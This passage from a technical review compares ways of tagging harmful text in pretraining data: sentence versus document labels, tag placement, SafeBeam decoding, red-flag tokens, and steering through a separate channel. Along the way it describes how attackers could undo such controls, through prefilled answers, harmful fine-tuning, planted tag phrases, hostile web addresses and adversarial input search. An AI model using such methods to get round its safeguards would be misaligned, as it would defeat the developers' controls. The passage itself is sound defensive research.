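A developer could tag pretraining data in the same way, by flagging each sentence that raises the score by more than a set amount. In the burglary plan, however, the score might not rise until the gloves appear, which would leave the first two steps untagged. In a document that is already abusive, another insult might hardly change the score. The method also takes much more compute, because scoring every prefix of a 40-sentence document means reading $1+2+\dots+40 = 820$ sentences instead of 40.

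### Maximum and average scores

Some scorers, such as Detoxify, work best on short text, and their scores for a whole report or novel may mean little. To label a whole document with such a scorer, a developer has to combine the scores of shorter pieces. Korbak and colleagues averaged sentence scores for their document filter. Maini and colleagues' embedding classifier splits text into chunks that fit its input length and keeps the highest score.

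Averaging sentence scores can hide a short harmful passage. If the two abusive sentences in the review score 0.9 and the other 38 score 0.01, the average is only about 0.05. A page on which every sentence scores 0.06 would rank as more toxic than the review.

Taking the maximum catches the abuse but produces more false alarms in long documents. Suppose the scorer wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless chunks and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it flags a harmless document of $n$ chunks is then

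$$1 - 0.99^n$$

For 20 chunks, this is 18 percent. The table shows how length affects both methods. The last column is for a hypothetical document in which one harmful chunk scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.02.

| Chunks in the document | False alarms with the maximum | Average score with one harmful chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.20 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.03 |

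Either method can therefore make the label depend partly on document length. If half of the harmless documents have one chunk and half have 20, about 95 percent of the documents wrongly flagged by taking the maximum will be long ones. The model would learn to associate the harmful label with long reports, novels and court judgments. With averaging, a harmful passage in a long document will usually be labelled harmless.

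In practice, mistakes within a document are rarely independent. A scorer that misreads one page of a medical textbook will probably misread others, so false alarms will cluster in fewer documents. If all the chunks in a document were right or wrong together, the false-alarm rate for a 20-chunk document would still be 1 percent. Longer chunks also reduce the problem because each document has fewer of them. However, Maini and colleagues' second scorer adds its own false alarms.

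A developer who wants to keep using the maximum chunk score can set a stricter threshold for longer documents. To keep false alarms at 1 percent for documents with 20 independent chunks, the scorer could wrongly flag only about 0.05 percent of harmless chunks, and a threshold that strict would miss more real harm. Requiring two flagged chunks would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss documents with a single harmful passage.

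Labelling each chunk by its own score is simpler. The scorer then mislabels 1 percent of harmless chunks however long the document is, and each mistake affects one chunk instead of all 20.

### Korbak and colleagues' comparison

Korbak and colleagues say that labels worked "substantially better" on sentences or lines of code than on whole documents, which earlier work such as *CTRL* had labelled. They don't publish numbers for this comparison or say whether the improvement was in toxicity, general ability or both.

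They also don't explain how they scored documents for the comparison. If they averaged sentence scores, as they did for the filter, documents with short abusive passages would often have been labelled "good". Some of the advantage of sentence labels could then come from better scores rather than shorter segments. Training one model on sentence labels and another on document labels based on the highest sentence score would help separate the two effects.

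Their evaluation used a different unit from their training labels. Detoxify scored each generated sample as a whole rather than sentence by sentence. The samples were short, so the test could pick up some harm that spans a few sentences, but not harm that builds up over several pages.

One study scored each line of Python code for violations of a style guide, and noted that whether a line breaks the rules can depend on the lines before it. So even an automatic checker that applies written rules sometimes needs more context than the segment it labels.

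### Token-level and document-level filtering

The nearest controlled evidence comes from filtering rather than tagging. Rathi and Radford tried to stop models from learning medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving what they learned about related subjects such as biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens.

One experiment compared token filtering with document filtering in 521-million-parameter models, with thresholds varied so that the filters removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology. The document filter had to discard more harmless text to reduce medical knowledge by the same amount.

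The gap grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. (These figures are for a version of token filtering that replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model couldn't read it even as context.)

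A more accurate classifier doesn't seem to explain why the token filter did better than the document filter. The token classifier had an F1 score of 0.89 on web text, and the document classifier had 0.94. The scores aren't directly comparable because they measure performance on different tasks, but the document classifier was good at its own task.

Rathi and Radford's token classifier also used the surrounding text. They built it on models that read in both directions, because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. Their classifier shows that a scorer can read a long passage and label a much smaller unit.

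Developers may not need detailed annotations to train such a scorer. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or sentences, then gave every token the label of the text it came from. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse at labelling tokens. They were also marginally less effective as filters, and the gap widened for larger models. For harmfulness tags, a developer might be able to train a sentence scorer on document labels collected from people.

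Small units should have less of an advantage for tagging than for filtering, because a model still learns from the harmless sentences in a tagged document, although it learns them as harmful text. Medical knowledge also differs from abuse, because a token-level label suits a technical term better than it suits an insult made of ordinary words. Rathi and Radford point out that a model trained without toxic text will still have seen the words in that text in other contexts. Giving every token its own tag would also double the length of the text.

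One of Rathi and Radford's results would probably not carry over to tags. They trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Tagging leaves the harmful text in the corpus, so the difference in familiarity would largely disappear.

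### Fixed segments of 128 tokens

Castillo and colleagues cut every document into segments of 128 tokens, using the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3, the model they used for scoring. A 280-token document becomes two full segments and one of 24 tokens. They chose this length because shorter segments need more memory and time during pretraining, but they don't report a comparison with other lengths.

They also scored each segment without the text before it. This saved computation and ensured that each label described only its own segment, instead of repeating what the model could already read in the context. As with single sentences, though, a boundary could split a set of instructions into two harmless-looking halves. Fixed-length segments can also cut a sentence in two.

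Taking the maximum over tokens can cause problems even in segments of 128 tokens. Castillo and colleagues counted a feature as active in a segment if it was active on any token, so the average segment had more than 1,000 active features, and they had to filter and merge these before the labels were manageable. For conversations, where they wanted finer control, they started a new segment at every change of speaker and split longer turns into pieces of 32 tokens, or roughly two sentences.

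### Opening and closing tags around a span

Tagged segments can vary in length. In *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, Dearnaley proposes putting an opening tag where a kind of behaviour starts and a closing tag where it ends. Dearnaley attributes this method to Korbak and colleagues, but they used a single token before each sentence, so their results don't test paired tags.

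To generate text, the developer would start with an opening "good" tag, then set the probabilities of the closing "good" tag and the opening "bad" tag to zero, so the whole reply would be inside a "good" span. If the training data contained long "good" spans, the label would still apply to the tenth sentence of a reply, unlike in Korbak and colleagues' toxicity experiment. Dearnaley also suggests recording the probability of each blocked tag before setting it to zero, as a warning that the model was about to switch to harmful text.

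Span tags need a scorer that can find where a harmful passage starts and ends. Rathi and Radford's method for labelling medical tokens suggests one way to do this. They started from tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features in another model, then repeatedly added neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activations. This let them label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".

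Developers usually cut long documents into shorter sequences for training. If a cut falls inside a harmful span, the next sequence starts with harmful text but no opening tag. Unless the developer repeats the opening tag there, the model will learn that text as untagged.

Dearnaley would keep document-level tags for context, such as fiction, research or high stakes. An invented detail is creative in a story but could be dangerous in medical advice. This division seems sensible because a document's genre rarely changes halfway through, but its harmfulness often does.

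In principle, span tags could mark just the two insults in the restaurant review and the entire burglary plan. But Dearnaley reports no experiments, so sentence labels remain the better-tested choice for abuse. For harmful instructions, a developer can get much of the benefit of span tags by scoring longer passages and labelling every sentence in a flagged passage as harmful.

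## Putting the tag before, inside or after the text

A language model processes text from left to right, so a tag can affect only the predictions that come after it, and the model can predict the tag only from the text before it.

### What the model learns from each position

Suppose a document $x$ has one label $f$. If the label comes first, the model learns how common each label is and what kind of text follows it. If the label comes last, the model learns to predict the text without help and then to judge it. Both orders describe the same joint probability:

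$$p(f)\,p(x \mid f) = p(x)\,p(f \mid x)$$

An ideal model trained on either order would therefore contain the same information, and a developer could convert one kind of prediction into the other. With labels in front, the developer can judge a text by computing its probability once after "bad" and once after "good":

$$\frac{p(\text{bad} \mid x)}{p(\text{good} \mid x)} = \frac{p(\text{bad})}{p(\text{good})} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{bad})}{p(x \mid \text{good})}$$

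This takes two passes over the text instead of one. With labels at the end, the developer can get "good" text by generating an answer, reading the model's probability of "good" after it, and accepting the answer with that probability. If the answer is rejected, the developer generates another. This takes about 1.1 tries on average if 90 percent of answers are good, but about 100 if an abusive prompt leaves only 1 percent good.

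The position therefore mostly determines which use is cheap.

| Position | What the model learns directly | Cheapest use |
|---|---|---|
| Before the text | What text follows each label | Asking for "good" text |
| After the text | Which label fits the finished text | Judging or ranking finished answers |
| Scattered inside the text | Whether the passage so far looks harmful, and how it continues after a warning | Checking unfinished text at every token |

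A label before a sentence is a mixed case, because it also comes after the previous sentence. When Korbak and colleagues' model predicts such a label, it is forecasting the next sentence rather than classifying the previous one.

Maini and colleagues scatter tags through flagged text and never put them in safe text, so a single tag shows that the whole passage was flagged. Everything after the first tag therefore follows a warning. Before the first tag, the model has to work out from the words alone whether a tag is coming.

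Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, so a label at the end of one document appears just before the next, and the model could associate it with the wrong text. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, when they added an identifier to each document so that a model could cite it. The citations were much worse until the researchers blocked attention across document boundaries. If a long document is split for training, an end label also appears only in the last piece. Fan and colleagues avoided this by attaching the label to every piece.

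### Masking the loss on the tag

With loss masking, the model reads the tag but isn't trained to predict it. Fan and colleagues masked tags that came before the text and trained on those that came after it. Masking a tag at the end would leave it with no effect on training, since the model has nothing left to predict after reading it.

Practice varies on whether to mask labels placed before the text, that is, exclude them from the training loss. Cui and colleagues left their quality labels unmasked in pretraining so that the model could learn how the label relates to the document. During fine-tuning, they put the label in the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation, and masked it. Their reason for not masking is weak, at least for a one-word label. The model has seen no text yet when it predicts the label, so it only learns how common each label is. It learns the relationship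 when it predicts the document from the label, and masking the label doesn't affect that.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the company StepFun's technical report on a 196-billion-parameter model, describes putting a line of metadata before each training example, giving its content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, about a fifth of pretraining, the model was trained to predict this line along with the text. After that, StepFun masked the line from the loss, so the model still received it as input but was no longer trained to predict it. StepFun hypothesized that the model had by then learned to use the metadata, so training could concentrate on the text itself. The report doesn't compare this schedule with masking the line from the start or never masking it.

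Masking a harmfulness tag in front of a document probably matters little. A one-token tag before 1,000 tokens of text makes up about 0.1 percent of the predictions, so masking it frees hardly any training effort. A longer metadata line before short examples makes up a larger share.

If scattered tags are masked from the loss, the correct answer at every remaining position is an ordinary token. Raising that token's probability lowers the probability of every other token, including the tag, so the tag's probability should fall to almost zero in harmful and harmless text alike. SafeBeam would then have no useful signal. StepFun's schedule would probably cause the same problem later, as the model gradually stopped predicting the tag after the switch. A developer who wants to use SafeBeam should therefore keep the tag in the loss until the end of training.

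### SafeBeam step by step

Ordinary beam search keeps several unfinished answers, called beams, and extends each by one token at a time, always keeping the most probable. Maini and colleagues added a check on the harmfulness tag. With $k$ beams, each step works like this:

1. Extend each beam with each of its $N$ most probable next tokens, which gives $kN$ candidates.
2. Run the model on every candidate and read the probability that the next token would be the harmfulness tag.
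3. Drop the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the $k$ most probable of the remaining candidates as the new beams.

Here is one step with two beams and three extensions each. The numbers are invented, and the prompt is "He was angry with his neighbour, so he".

| Candidate | Probability of the continuation | Probability that the tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
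| "put glass" | 0.15 | 0.035 | Dropped for its tag probability |
| "wrote to" | 0.12 | 0.002 | Kept |
| "put up" | 0.08 | 0.003 | Kept |
| "put sugar" | 0.06 | 0.021 | Dropped for its tag probability |
| "wrote threats" | 0.05 | 0.030 | Dropped for its tag probability |
| "wrote a" | 0.04 | 0.006 | Passes the tag check but is too improbable |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "put glass" and "wrote to". SafeBeam drops "put glass", although it is the most probable continuation, because the model predicts a warning soon after it.

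The tag itself can also be one of the extensions. A candidate that ends in the tag is certain to belong to a flagged passage, so the probability of another tag following it is as high as it can be, and SafeBeam will nearly always drop it. If SafeBeam keeps such a candidate, the answer ends at the tag.

The check in step 2 takes a lot of compute. Sam and colleagues ran SafeBeam with 10 beams for 256 tokens. They don't give $N$, but if it were also 10, the model would process 100 candidates for every new token, compared with 10 for ordinary beam search and one for ordinary sampling.

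Sampling after a "good" label takes no more compute than ordinary sampling. The label changes the probabilities of all continuations, so it can make an otherwise rare harmless continuation likely. SafeBeam selects only from candidates that are already probable under the model, and it keeps half of them even if all are harmful.

However, a "good" label works only if the developer supplies it, whereas SafeBeam doesn't need one. Cui and colleagues found that when they left out the quality label at test time, their model performed about as well as one trained without labels. They measured mathematics and programming, not harm, but a model trained on "good" and "bad" labels could similarly lose most of the benefit without the label.

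### The probability of a scattered tag

The derivation below gives how high the tag's probability should be in harmful text. It assumes an ideal predictor and is not based on measurements of any trained model.

Let $r$ be the insertion rate, and let "harmful" mean that the scorer flagged the passage. Tags appear only in flagged passages, at random positions, so the probability that the next token is a tag is

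$$p(\text{tag next} \mid \text{context}) = r \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{context})$$

At an insertion rate of 5 percent, the tag's probability cannot exceed 0.05, even in the most abusive text. Ordinary sampling would rarely pick the tag at any given step, so SafeBeam checks the tag's probability instead of whether the tag appears in the output.

The context also includes the absence of earlier tags. A flagged passage has a probability of only $1-r$ of getting through each position without a tag, while an unflagged passage never has one. After $n$ untagged tokens, the odds that the passage was flagged are therefore

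$$\text{odds} = O \times (1-r)^n$$

where $O$ is the odds based on the words alone. At $r = 0.05$, 100 untagged tokens multiply the odds by $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$.

Suppose the words alone suggest odds of 99 to 1 that the passage was flagged. After 100 untagged tokens, the odds fall to about 0.59 to 1, or a probability of 37 percent. The tag's probability is then $0.05 \times 0.37 \approx 0.018$, compared with almost 0.05 if the model ignored the missing tags. The lower estimate is correct because, in training, the scorer had missed most passages that looked this harmful and had no tag in their first 100 tokens.

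The effect depends strongly on the insertion rate. The table shows the tag's probability for the same odds of 99 to 1.

| Untagged tokens so far | $r = 0.03$ | $r = 0.05$ | $r = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| 50 | 2.9% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.02% | Practically zero |

The highest rate gives the strongest signal at the start and the weakest after 100 tokens. Missing tags cancel out odds of 99 to 1 after about 151 tokens at a rate of 3 percent, 90 at 5 percent and 44 at 10 percent.

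More harmful words can slow the decline. At a 5 percent rate, each untagged token provides 0.074 bits of evidence that the passage is harmless, so the words have to provide at least that much evidence of harm per token to keep the tag's probability steady. They can't do so indefinitely. If the scorer misses one in 100 passages of some kind and the words don't show which, $O$ can't go above 99 to 1, however long the abuse continues.

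### Why ranking works and a fixed alarm does not

Putting the two formulas together gives

$$p(\text{tag next}) = r\,\frac{O\,(1-r)^n}{1 + O\,(1-r)^n}$$

For a fixed $r$ and $n$, this always increases with $O$. SafeBeam compares candidates with the same prompt and length, so missing tags reduce the odds by the same factor for all of them. The candidates with the most harmful words still have the highest tag probabilities, so SafeBeam drops the same half as it would if missing tags carried no information.

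An alarm that goes off at a fixed tag probability doesn't have this protection. If a developer sets the threshold at 0.01 and the insertion rate is 5 percent per token, the alarm goes off at the start of a text when the odds that the text is harmful, judged from its words alone, are at least 1 to 4. The required odds rise to 42 to 1 after 100 untagged tokens and to about 7,100 to 1 after 200. If the scorer's misses limit the odds to 99 to 1, the alarm can no longer go off by then.

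In theory, the developer can correct for this by working back from the tag's probability $p$ to the odds from the words alone:

$$O = \frac{p}{(r-p)\,(1-r)^n}$$

An alarm on $O$ would then mean the same thing at any length. But after 200 tokens the correction multiplies the odds by almost 30,000, so even a small error in the model's estimate for a harmless text could set off the alarm. SafeBeam's ranking may also become noisier in long answers, especially at high insertion rates, because a real model estimates very small probabilities less reliably.

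The derivation also suggests an easy experiment. If a developer blocks the tag and otherwise samples normally, the untagged text should push the model towards continuations typical of unflagged passages, and more strongly as the text gets longer. The absence of tags would then work like a weak "good" label. None of the published tests of scattered tags isolates this effect.

### A red flag that ignores missing tags

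Another training method avoids the problem. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, fine-tuned three chat models to predict a "red flag" token during harmful answers. They picked a random insertion point in each harmful answer, usually near the start, and trained the model to predict the flag at every position up to and including that point (after a minimum offset for two of the models).

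The model therefore reads a stretch of harmful text without a flag and still learns that the flag should come next. A missing flag is no longer evidence that the text is harmless, so a fixed alarm threshold makes sense. Xhonneux and colleagues set theirs at a flag probability of 0.001 for two models and 0.01 for the third. They also put harmful requests after harmless conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens and found that the model predicted the flag as well as in short conversations. This result fits the explanation but doesn't test it directly, because most of the added text was harmless.

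They also compared a flag at random positions with one that always came first in the answer. The two did about equally well against most attacks, including one where the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. But after an attacker had fine-tuned the model on about 100 harmful examples and the researchers had reapplied their flag training as an add-on, the version with random positions gave a much better trade-off between catching harmful answers and raising false alarms. A model that learns the flag only in the first position has learned mainly to judge the request, so it makes sense that this version would be more fragile.

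Pretraining can't copy this method directly, because the model also has to learn the next word at each of those positions. A developer could instead leave the tags out of the text and add a small extra loss for the tag at every position in a flagged passage. If this loss had a weight of 0.05, the ideal tag probability would be about 0.05 times the probability that the passage was flagged, and missing tags would have no effect. But the model would never read a tag, so it couldn't learn how text continues after one. No one seems to have tried this in a pretraining experiment.

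### Insertion rates of 3, 5 and 10 percent

Maini and colleagues tested three insertion rates and found that 5 percent gave the lowest attack success rate. They describe this insertion rate as a balance between keeping the tags sparse and giving the model enough training signal.

The paper doesn't report the attack success rates, so we can't tell whether tagging at 5 percent beat the other rates by ten points or by half a point. It also doesn't say how many times each model was trained or whether the tests used SafeBeam. All three models had the rephrased text, refusals and moral education in their training data, so the best tagging rate for a corpus with tags alone could be different. The paper says it explores different tag placements as well as tagging rates, but it reports results only for the rates.

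The derivation is compatible with a 5 percent tag rate being best but doesn't predict it. At 3 percent, a flagged passage of 1,000 tokens has about 30 tags, so the model gets fewer examples of where tags belong. At 10 percent it has about 100, but the tag's probability falls sharply after a few dozen untagged tokens. Both effects could hurt SafeBeam, and the derivation doesn't show where they balance.

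Higher rates also add more noise to training. The tags are placed at random, so even an ideal model can't predict where they will fall. Once a model has identified a passage as flagged, this uncertainty adds 0.19 bits of loss per position at a rate of 3 percent, 0.29 at 5 percent and 0.47 at 10 percent. This loss occurs only in the flagged share of the corpus, so the overall effect should be small, but it's a reason not to choose a higher rate than necessary.

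A developer could reasonably start with the 5 percent rate. Testing 1 or 2 percent would be especially useful, since the signal would last longer in long answers.

### Topics and web addresses before or after the text

No published study compares the same harmfulness tag in different positions. The closest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, who tested quality scores, web addresses and two kinds of topic labels both before and after the text. For quality scores, the better position depended on how fine-grained the scores were. The coarse topic labels came from a fixed list of topics and formats. For the fine labels, a language model described the topic and format in a few words of its own. The table shows average accuracy on their nine tests.

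| Metadata | Before the text, masked | After the text, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Web addresses helped clearly more when placed before the text, while topic labels worked equally well in either position. With fine topic labels after the text, the model needed 80 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Fan and colleagues suggest that having to predict the label encourages the model to summarise the document internally. But most of the gain came from two of the nine tests, LAMBADA and the easier of two sets of science questions.

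Another experiment used both positions at once, with the web address before the text and a coarse quality score after it. This did no better than the web address alone, which suggests that the benefits of labels in the two positions don't add up, at least for general ability.

The most useful result for harmfulness tags is that predicting a label after the text didn't lower average accuracy for any of the metadata tested. The experiment doesn't show whether such a label makes a model better at avoiding harm.

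### Document identifiers at the start, at the end or after every sentence

Khalifa and colleagues tested positions more directly, because their model had to produce the label. They continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 synthetic documents containing facts about invented people. Each document had its own identifier, which they placed at the start, at the end or after every sentence. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and cite the right document, and tested it on the other half.

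The model cited documents poorly when each had a single identifier at the start or the end. With an identifier after every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47 percent of its correct answers. An identifier at the end also worked reasonably well if the model first recited the rest of the document.

The researchers attribute the failure of end identifiers to a mismatch between training and testing. In training, the model always saw the complete document before it had to produce the identifier, but in the test it had only one fact from the document. A harmfulness tag at the end of each document could fail in the same way. The model would learn to judge complete documents, but SafeBeam needs it to judge half-finished answers. The tag should be easier to learn than an identifier, since millions of documents share it, but the mismatch would remain.

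Putting an identifier after every sentence made the training text about 80 percent longer and hurt the prediction of ordinary Wikipedia text more than any other placement. Each identifier was several tokens long and the sentences were short, so a one-token tag would add far less length. If sentences average 20 tokens, a one-token tag after each one takes up about as much space as scattered tags do at Maini and colleagues' rate.

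Putting identifiers at the start made the model much less accurate at answering questions and much worse at predicting ordinary text, even though the identifier appeared only once per document. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to expect an identifier before recalling a fact and did worse without one. Label dropout is meant to prevent this kind of dependence, and Fan and colleagues left out the metadata 10 percent of the time.

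Putting tags after sentences would also make a missing tag matter less, provided that the scorer rates each sentence separately. Scattered tags all depend on one decision about the whole passage, so every untagged token makes it less likely that the passage was flagged. If each tag describes only the sentence before it, a missing tag is evidence mainly about that sentence, and the model can still predict a tag after the next one. A decoder would have to wait until the end of a sentence to read the tag's probability, but that probability could be close to 1 instead of at most 0.05. This looks like the most promising alternative to random positions, although it too is untested for harm.

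## Special tokens, plain words or a separate channel

A tag can be a new token used only for tagging, a phrase in ordinary words, or a signal sent to the model separately from the text. The form determines how much the tag means to the model at first, how much space it takes up and who can insert it later.

### New tokens and ordinary phrases

A model looks up a list of learned numbers, called an *embedding*, for each token. A new token's embedding usually starts as random numbers. Maini and colleagues call their tag "potentially unsafe content", but that name is never part of the model's input, so the model would learn the same thing if the tag had a different name.

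A plain-word tag is made of tokens that also appear elsewhere in the corpus. At the start of pretraining, these tokens are as meaningless to the model as a new one, but it soon connects "toxic" with insults, and also with chemical waste and bad loans. These associations help when there is little labelled text to learn from, but they also prevent the developer from fully controlling what the label means.

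Phrases take up more space than special tokens. A special token uses one position, while a one- or two-sentence reason might use 35. Adding 35 tokens before a 1,000-token document hardly matters, but adding them before every 20-token sentence would nearly triple the length of the text. At Maini and colleagues' 5 percent rate, every 1,000 tokens of text would have 50 such reasons inserted, adding 1,750 tokens.

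Special tokens are easier to protect. A developer can configure the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so that nothing a user types ever turns into the tag. The developer can also set the tag's probability to zero in the output without affecting any ordinary word. Neither measure works for a phrase. Anyone can type "toxicity: 0.1", or put it on a web page that the model will later read, and blocking the word "toxicity" would stop the model from discussing the subject. (The protection ends if an attacker has the weights, because they can then feed the model any token they like.)

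SafeBeam also works best with a single token, because it can read that token's probability in one step. If the warning is written in plain words, such as "insults a group" or "abuses a minority", its probability is spread over many wordings, and the first word of each also has harmless uses.

The advantage of phrases is that a developer can vary and combine them. A model trained on some documents tagged "describes violence" and others tagged "gives no instructions" may respond sensibly to both tags together, even if no training document had both.

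### Steering with a web address

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* introduces MeCo, a method that trains models with each document's web address in front of the text until the cooldown.

Replacing every web address with a random string left average accuracy on ten tests at 56.7 percent, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. So for general ability, the label only had to show which documents belonged together.

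A developer can also invent new addresses if they are readable, whereas a new random string would mean nothing to the model. The researchers put a suitable invented address, such as one for a fact quiz, before the questions in each of the ten tests. This raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7 to 57.2 percent and left the ordinary model's almost unchanged. The choice of address could matter much more on a single test. With no worked examples in the prompt, the MeCo model scored 54.7 percent on CommonsenseQA without an address, 53.6 percent with 4chan's address and 60.9 percent with a trivia site's.

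To test for harmful output, the researchers drew 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens, using only the address of English Wikipedia as the prompt, and scored them with Detoxify. They report that toxicity was several times lower than for an ordinary model given no address, but they show the average scores only in a chart. The address also made the ordinary model less toxic, although that model was never trained with addresses in front of documents. It presumably learned the association from web pages that mention Wikipedia.

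Using web addresses as tags to get cleaner text takes little extra work, since the addresses come with the corpus. But a Wikipedia address leads the model to write an encyclopedia article, which is rarely abusive, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could write a casual, friendly forum post without abuse. It also didn't include hostile prompts, and a user who can write the context can just as easily supply 4chan's address.

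### Five labels against written critiques

Cui and colleagues directly compared short labels with written explanations, but for quality rather than harm. In their method, Introspective Training, a language model (Qwen3-30B-A3B) scored each document from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency. It then gave an overall score and a critique of one or two sentences.

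The researchers put either a label or the critique before the document. The label was in square brackets and had five levels, from "low" to "high". It was written in ordinary tokens so that the vocabulary didn't change. They tested labels on models of 7.5 and 12 billion parameters, but critiques only on the 7.5-billion-parameter model.

At test time, the developer has to supply a label or critique for an answer that doesn't exist yet. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to find typical critiques in the training data, and prepared 27 prefixes for mathematics and 23 for code. The shortest include "High quality content." and "Poor quality content." They tried each relevant prefix on the tests to find the best.

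In the main comparison, the researchers took a 7.5-billion-parameter model already trained on 95 billion tokens and trained it on about 106 billion more. Only the mathematics and code documents from two sources had annotations. The average in the table covers eight tests. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. The researchers tested the model trained without annotations twice, once with a choice between the five labels and once with a choice between the critiques, using no prefix either time.

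| Training text | Prefix at test time | Average | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | Label or none | 46.8 | 29.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 |
| No annotations | Critique or none | 49.6 | 29.7 | 48.7 | 46.0 |
| Labels | Label | 53.1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| Critiques | Critique | 55.7 | 59.5 | 46.5 | 54.9 |

The model trained on critiques scored 2.6 points higher than the one trained on labels, which Cui and colleagues present as evidence for feedback in natural language. But critiques may simply be better prompts. In the first two rows, the model trained without annotations also scored 2.8 points higher when the researchers could choose its prefix from critiques rather than labels. Compared with that model and the same choice of prefixes, training on critiques added 6.1 points and training on labels added 6.3.

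The critiques' lead also depends on one test, GSM8K, where they were 18.3 points ahead. Their average lead on the other seven tests was only 0.4 points. The corpus included GSM8K's training questions, and another model trained with labels, on a fully annotated corpus, scored 68.5 on the test. Because GSM8K scores vary this much between two uses of the same labels, they can't establish which form is better.

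When the researchers trained separate models on mathematics or code alone, the labels did better on three of four tests. (MBPP consists of basic Python problems.)

| Training text | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.7 | 49.6 |
| Critiques | 46.8 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 47.5 |
| Labels, best one for each test | 52.1 | 49.0 | 44.8 | 60.6 |

Cui and colleagues attribute the poor MBPP result for critiques to a rubric written for prose. That may be true, but the labels came from the same rubric.

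Labels below "high" often worked better. In the main comparison, "medium-high" gave the best average, 1.4 points above "high". In the code model, "high" scored 36.0 on HumanEval and "medium-low" scored 44.8. Only about 3.5 percent of the code had received the top score, and the researchers found that these examples had a narrow, formulaic style. In an earlier version of the MBPP test, "high" made the model rename functions more descriptively, so 58 percent of its answers had the wrong function name, and nearly all of those failed. With the "high" label, the model reproduced whatever the highest-scoring documents had in common. A harmfulness label called "safest" could have the same effect, for instance by making the text bland or childish.

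The annotation itself is fairly cheap. Cui and colleagues count the total computation as

$$6\,N_{\text{train}}\,T_{\text{train}} + 2\,N_{\text{judge}}\,T_{\text{judge}}$$

where $N$ is a model's number of parameters and $T$ the number of tokens it processes. The judge uses about 3 of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Reading the 16.4 billion annotated tokens therefore takes about $1.0 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 2 percent of the $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ for training. The judge's own reasoning adds to this. One pass produces both the label and the critique, so choosing critiques costs extra only in the length of the training text.

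### A channel that the text cannot write to

The model receives special tokens and phrases in the same stream as the user's words, so a long, hostile conversation can outweigh a "good" label at the start. Castillo and colleagues therefore put the labels in a separate stream.

Their labels come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks another model's activations down into many separate features. The researchers started with 65,536 features, discarded those that were unclear, too rare or too common, and grouped the rest by meaning. For their 3-billion-parameter model, they kept 844 groups, or units. Training then works like this:

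1. For each segment of text, the program lists up to 48 units that are active in it and up to 48 that are not.
2. A second network, the encoder, reads this list.
3. The main network reads the encoder's output while it predicts the segment. Information flows only in this direction, so nothing in the text changes what the encoder has computed.
4. The main network also learns to predict which units will be active in the next segment.

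The researchers also had to make the model use the channel, since the preceding text is often enough to predict what comes next. At 15 percent of the boundaries between segments, they swapped in the continuation of another document. The preceding text is then much less useful for predicting what follows, so the model has to rely on the units.

To generate text, the model predicts the units for its next segment and feeds them to the encoder, and the developer mixes in the units for the desired behaviour. The text influences the predicted units, so an attacker could use it to change them indirectly. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this but expect that an attacker would need access to the weights to exploit it.

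For a controlled test, they trained a 412-million-parameter model with the channel and an earlier set of 2,074 units, and an ordinary 399-million-parameter model on the same data. They steered both towards topics such as mortgages or ecology, then tried to suppress the topic by adding text to the user's request. A language model rated how strongly the topic came through on a scale from 0 to 2. The model with the channel responded to steering more strongly, or more fluently at the same strength. With the added text, it still scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83 with any steering method.

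That difference is large, but it doesn't show that a separate channel beats special tokens. The ordinary model had no labels in pretraining, so the comparison changes both the labels and the channel. A third model, trained with the same labels inserted as tokens in the text, would separate their effects.

The results at 3 billion parameters allow a partial comparison with plain words. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an openly available model of similar size, on conversations with a written steering instruction in the prompt. Without an attack, the fine-tuned model followed the topic more closely than the model with the channel, scoring 1.61 against 1.31. When an automated search looked for wordings that would undo the steering, the fine-tuned model kept 85 percent of its score and the channel model kept 92 percent, so the fine-tuned model probably still scored higher. The channel had a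 clear advantage when the attacker could use the weights to optimise the added input. The fine-tuned model's score then fell to 0.56, while the channel model's stayed above 1.

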